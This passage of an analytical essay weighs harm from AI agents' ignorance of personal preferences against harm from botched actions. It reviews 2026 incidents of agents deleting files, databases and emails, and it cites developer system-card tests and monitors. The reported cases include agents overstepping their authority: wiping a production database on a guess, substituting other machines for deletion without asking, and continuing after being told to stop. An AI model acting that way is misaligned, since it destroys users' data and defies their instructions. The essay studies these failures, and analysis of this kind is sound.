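On the other hand, most personal preferences are mild, such as which shelf the mugs go on. The serious harm comes from the few that are both strong and impossible to satisfy after the robot's mistake. Owners can also adapt. Someone who understands that a robot has no information about a pebble she values may put it in a drawer, whereas hardly anyone would think to protect a house from a robot that floods kitchens.

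### The deletions of 2026

News reports from 2026 describe many cases in which AI agents destroyed things their users wanted. Nearly all involve files. Broadly, there are three ways this can happen:

- The agent doesn't know the user's preference. It might delete a three-second recording with a meaningless name, which is the last voicemail from the user's mother.
- The agent doesn't recognise the object. It might take a folder of finished work for a folder of temporary copies.
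- The agent botches the action. It might try to move a folder and delete it instead.

The table lists five of the best-known cases.

| Month | Task | What the agent deleted | What the user recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Organise a desktop | Family photographs covering 15 years | The photographs |
| April | Routine work on a company's systems | The company's main database and its backups | Not everything: about three months of data lost |
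| August | Write a script to clear temporary files | A developer's 700 GB home directory | Most of it |
| September | Repair some software using copies | 48,218 working files | Nothing from the project's local version history |
| November | Update page numbers in a syllabus | The syllabus and a year of lecture notes | The files |

The photographs belonged to the wife of Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist. According to The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, he asked Claude Cowork, a desktop agent from Anthropic, to organise her desktop. The agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and he gave it. By his account, it then tried to rename a folder but deleted it instead. It had used the command line, so the photographs never went to the trash, and iCloud had already synced the change. Apple's support staff told him about a feature that keeps deleted files for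 30 days.

Wanting to keep family photographs is a near-universal preference, even though these particular photographs are personal keepsakes. An agent could guess it without knowing anything about this family. The agent did ask a question first, but it was about different files, so the answer couldn't prevent a botched rename.

The August case is the clearest example of a botched action. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Sebastien Guillemot was tired of agents leaving junk in his temporary folder and asked Claude Fable to write a script to clean it up. Anthropic's software rated the script as risky and switched him to lower-end models, first Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 then tested whether the script would refuse to delete important directories, including his home directory, which holds his own files.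 The test correctly marked the home directory as dangerous, but the step that cleaned up after the test used the same variable name, so it deleted the home directory.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a weaker model may have contributed to the deletion, which is plausible but unproven. Either way, a missing preference can't explain it, because the purpose of the test was to protect that directory.

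In the September case, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a developer who had told Claude Code to work on copies and leave his originals alone. According to Centrum.cz's Czech report *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent wrote a script to delete an old test copy, which contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction looks like a folder but leads to another folder elsewhere on the computer. The script had a safeguard against following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but not against following junctions. The script followed the junctions into the real project and deleted 48,218 files there, along with the 7,332 it was meant to delete, in 103 seconds.

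This is closer to a failure to recognise an object. The junctions are a little like the pebble, since both look ordinary and matter because of a connection that isn't obvious. But the agent could have checked the computer's record of where every junction led, while the owner's home contains no record of where the pebble came from.

In November, an AI agent accidentally deleted the teaching notes of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* reports that he recovered them through Dropbox and shared the story publicly as a warning. In a message to him, the agent blamed its own "carelessness". Tom's Hardware contrasts such accidents with "misplaced initiative", in which an agent decides to do something nobody requested.

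The April case involved that kind of initiative. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* says that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Blaze Media's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data*, the agent had run into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment, and it repeated a rule against destructive commands that the user hasn't requested.

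Such messages are weak evidence about causes, because a language model writes them after the event and may describe a plausible mistake rather than the actual one. The message does show that the model could state the rule, though stating a rule is easier than following it.

### Would a perfect forecast have prevented them?

We can sort these cases by asking what each agent would have done if the flawless simulator from the slippery plate example had shown it exactly what its next command would delete. An agent that would still have gone ahead lacked the relevant preference, while one that would have stopped had the preference but didn't foresee the deletion.

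A forecast would probably have stopped the agent in all five cases. Almost any current model would answer correctly if asked whether users want to keep their family photographs, home directories or lecture notes. Judging by the published accounts, the agents made mistakes of execution or recognition, and violated preferences that nearly everyone shares.

Several other reports from 2026 look similar. In August an agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. HotHardware mentions a user who asked an agent to find duplicate articles and lost a dissertation, along with applications and parts of the operating system. The loss of operating system files shows that the agent didn't just misjudge how much the user valued the dissertation.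 The cause is less clear in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an October story about an agent with access to a production server.

The best candidate for harm from an unknown personal preference is a February incident involving Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta. She had tried an assistant called OpenClaw on a test account without trouble, but when she connected it to her main mailbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails, according to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив*. People differ in which old emails they want to keep, so the assistant may well have lacked information about which ones mattered to her. But it also continued after she told it to stop, and understanding that instruction requires no knowledge of her personal preferences.

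The distinction between ignorance and carelessness isn't always sharp, though. How much an agent should check before deleting something depends on how bad a mistake would be. If training has taught a model to treat lost files as minor compared with an unfinished task, it will check too little, and its mistakes will look like carelessness. The model might still answer correctly if asked whether the files matter. Pochampally's experiments, in which models chose caution more often as judges than as agents, fit this explanation but don't establish it for any of these cases.

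### What developers measure

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what risks they found. The cards are better evidence than news stories in one respect, because the company decides in advance what to count.

In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI says that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run commands that destroy data. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt such commands when the user edited files while the model was working, so it trained the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

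OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for newer models on a test of this behaviour. The testers added simulated user changes to the files, then measured how often the model avoided overwriting them and how often it also completed the task.

| Model | Avoided overwriting the user's work | Avoided it and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
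| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models, was slightly worse than its predecessor at leaving the user's work alone. OpenAI had previously added extra instructions to be cautious but relied on training alone for GPT-5.6, which may explain some of the difference. The testers designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so the scores don't mean that Sol overwrites something in 17 per cent of ordinary jobs.

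OpenAI also estimated how models behave in ordinary work. It took the beginnings of real coding sessions by its own staff, had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue them with simulated tools, and used an automated monitor to grade what each model did. When OpenAI had Sol try to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones, Sol mistook the simulated one for the real one 42 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Sol acted in seriously objectionable ways more often than GPT-5.5 did, though OpenAI says the absolute rates remained low.

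In one case from internal use, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code, possibly losing some unsaved work. This looks partly like a failure to recognise the target, but the mismatched names were an obvious warning sign, and hardly anyone who names three things for deletion wants an agent to substitute three others.

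OpenAI attributes much of this behaviour to the model's eagerness to finish and to its reading instructions too permissively. The model tends to assume an action is allowed unless the user has clearly forbidden it. This matters for personal preferences too, because an owner who never thought to mention her pebble hasn't forbidden anything. Zhang and colleagues use the opposite rule, under which a robot leaves anything uncertain alone until the owner gives permission.

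The next model, Astra, did better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra for higher-severity behaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in tests of browsing and office work.

Results for Anthropic's models also vary. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported an increase in overly independent behaviour when the model operated a computer. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.8 was the model that deleted Guillemot's home directory. Anthropic also reported that the more capable Mythos 5 still sometimes took such actions. These findings come from the companies that sell the models, although a company has little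 to gain by inventing faults in its own product.

All of these measurements can miss harm caused by ignorance of personal preferences, which limits their use in comparing the two kinds of ignorance. OpenAI's category for serious cases covers behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". According to a set of notes called *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic uses "reckless" for ignoring constraints that are either common sense or explicitly stated. Neither definition covers an unusual wish that the user never mentioned. If an agent deleted the mother's voicemail during a clean-up, the action would appear to the monitor as the requested removal of a tiny recording with a meaningless name, and there would be no reason to flag it.

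A developer could halve the number of flagged actions without protecting any more keepsakes. The measurements give some information about botched actions and violations of shared preferences, but they don't show whether personal preferences account for more harm or less.

### Robots that already live with people

Saisubramanian and colleagues cite two accidents with robot vacuum cleaners as their evidence from real homes. One involved the woman's hair in South Korea. In the other, in Florida in 2016, a robot ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. The team also set up a public collection where researchers can report new cases.

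Two accidents are too few to estimate a rate, but as with the file deletions, neither owner had an unusual preference. The machine in Florida failed to recognise what was on the floor, and almost anyone would have wanted it to stop.

Robot vacuum cleaners have few opportunities to violate personal preferences, because people keep few of the things they treasure on the floor. This doesn't mean that household robots in general rarely violate them, since a robot with arms that can reach a shelf would have many more opportunities. But even the best agents in *RobotAgentBench* were poor at tidying up, so for now a clumsy gripper may be a bigger danger to a keepsake such as a pebble than a wrong guess about its value.

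### A lost pebble doesn't make the news

A loss reaches a newspaper only if the owner notices it, connects it with the agent, and tells people about it, and somebody then finds the story interesting. A missing archive of family photographs easily meets all these conditions. The developer's Reddit post about his 48,218 files attracted over 1,400 comments in five days, according to 24tv.ua. A post about a missing pebble would probably attract very few.

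This effect could be very large. Suppose one in 100 people who lose a photo archive to an agent ends up in the news, but only one in 100,000 who lose a pebble does. Ten stories about archives would suggest about 1,000 lost archives. If there were no stories about pebbles, the number of lost pebbles could be anywhere from zero to about 300,000 (the upper end of a 95 per cent range). These reporting rates are invented, but they show why a lack of stories about pebbles is such weak evidence that few are lost.

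Another reason to expect botched actions to dominate the reports is that an agent can often detect a botched deletion, because the result differs from the plan. Davidov's agent responded with an "oops", and the September agent wrote "I broke something". But an agent that deletes the voicemail on purpose gets the result it planned, so it would report that it had tidied the desktop.

This also affects whether people can reverse the damage. Mint reports that Davidov was relieved to hear about the error immediately, since he could otherwise have missed the 30-day limit for recovering files. Someone who isn't told about the voicemail may not look for it until an anniversary, months after the last copy has gone. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* notes that Claude Code's built-in undo doesn't restore files that the agent deletes with typed system commands. A physical home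 has no equivalent of iCloud or Dropbox, so the file cases understate how hard it would be to repair losses caused by a robot that puts out the rubbish.

News coverage has other weaknesses. The five cases in the table are based mainly on the affected users' accounts, and Fadilpašić's story depends on a single Reddit post that has since disappeared. The users may have described events accurately, but they were not neutral, and some of their technical explanations came from the agent that had made the mistake. The cases also involve people with an audience, such as an investor and a law professor. Most of the cases concern Anthropic's products, perhaps only because many people use those products to work with files.

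Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that milder side effects are more common than catastrophic ones but that people often overlook them. That seems right, though they don't give a count. It doesn't show which kind of ignorance causes more harm, however, because a mild side effect doesn't necessarily violate a personal preference. Nearly everyone would prefer not to have a scuffed wall, though the damage is mild, and losing a keepsake can be devastating even though its value is personal.

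### What happens as agents improve?

One argument is that a growing share of the harm from ignorance will come from not knowing personal preferences. Models keep getting better at predicting what most people want, which reduces their ignorance of near-universal preferences. But a robot can't work out where a particular pebble came from by knowing what most people want, so it will still lack this kind of knowledge about individuals.

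Suppose robots currently do 60 units of harm a year through ignorance of shared preferences, 20 through ignorance of personal ones, and 120 through botched actions. Ignorance of personal preferences then accounts for 25 per cent of the harm from ignorance. If better priors reduce the 60 to 6 and nothing else changes, that share rises to 20 / 26, or about 77 per cent, even though the harm from ignorance of personal preferences is still 20 units. Botched actions now account for 82 per cent of all harm, up from 60 per cent. Ignorance of personal preferences can therefore cause most of the harm from ignorance while most harm overall has other causes.

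The argument is fairly convincing for language-model agents. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 could guess most preferences about places and handling without any evidence about the person, so it already has much of the easy knowledge. The argument's weakest assumption is that nothing else changes. Memory, better questions and a rule against throwing things away without approval would also reduce the 20, and a developer might put more effort into these once most of the shared gaps were gone. The argument also depends on models using the shared knowledge they have, which Zhao and colleagues found they often fail to do.

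It also leaves out rare disasters. A single shared gap in agents' knowledge that caused house fires could outweigh thousands of lost keepsakes, and a few years without such fires wouldn't rule them out. Near-universal preferences therefore deserve more attention if "more harm" means the worst possible outcome. If it means what an ordinary owner is likely to suffer from an agent's ignorance, personal preferences are probably already the larger problem for agents built on current language models, though this rests on the argument above and not on any count of losses.

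The claim about botched actions is better supported for now because it fits the known incidents, but botched actions are also more likely to be reported. The claim may become less true as execution improves. Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol, and if improvement continues at anything like that rate, the number of botched actions could fall quickly. Household robots will probably take longer to improve because they also have to grip objects.

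As robots improve, unknown personal preferences could even cause more harm. People supervise a clumsy robot closely and keep it away from anything valuable. Once it has gone a year without breaking a plate, its owner may go out and leave it to clear the loft. It could then handle a hundred unusual objects in an afternoon, and if it threw away a pebble the owner wanted to keep, nobody would be there to take it out of the rubbish bag.
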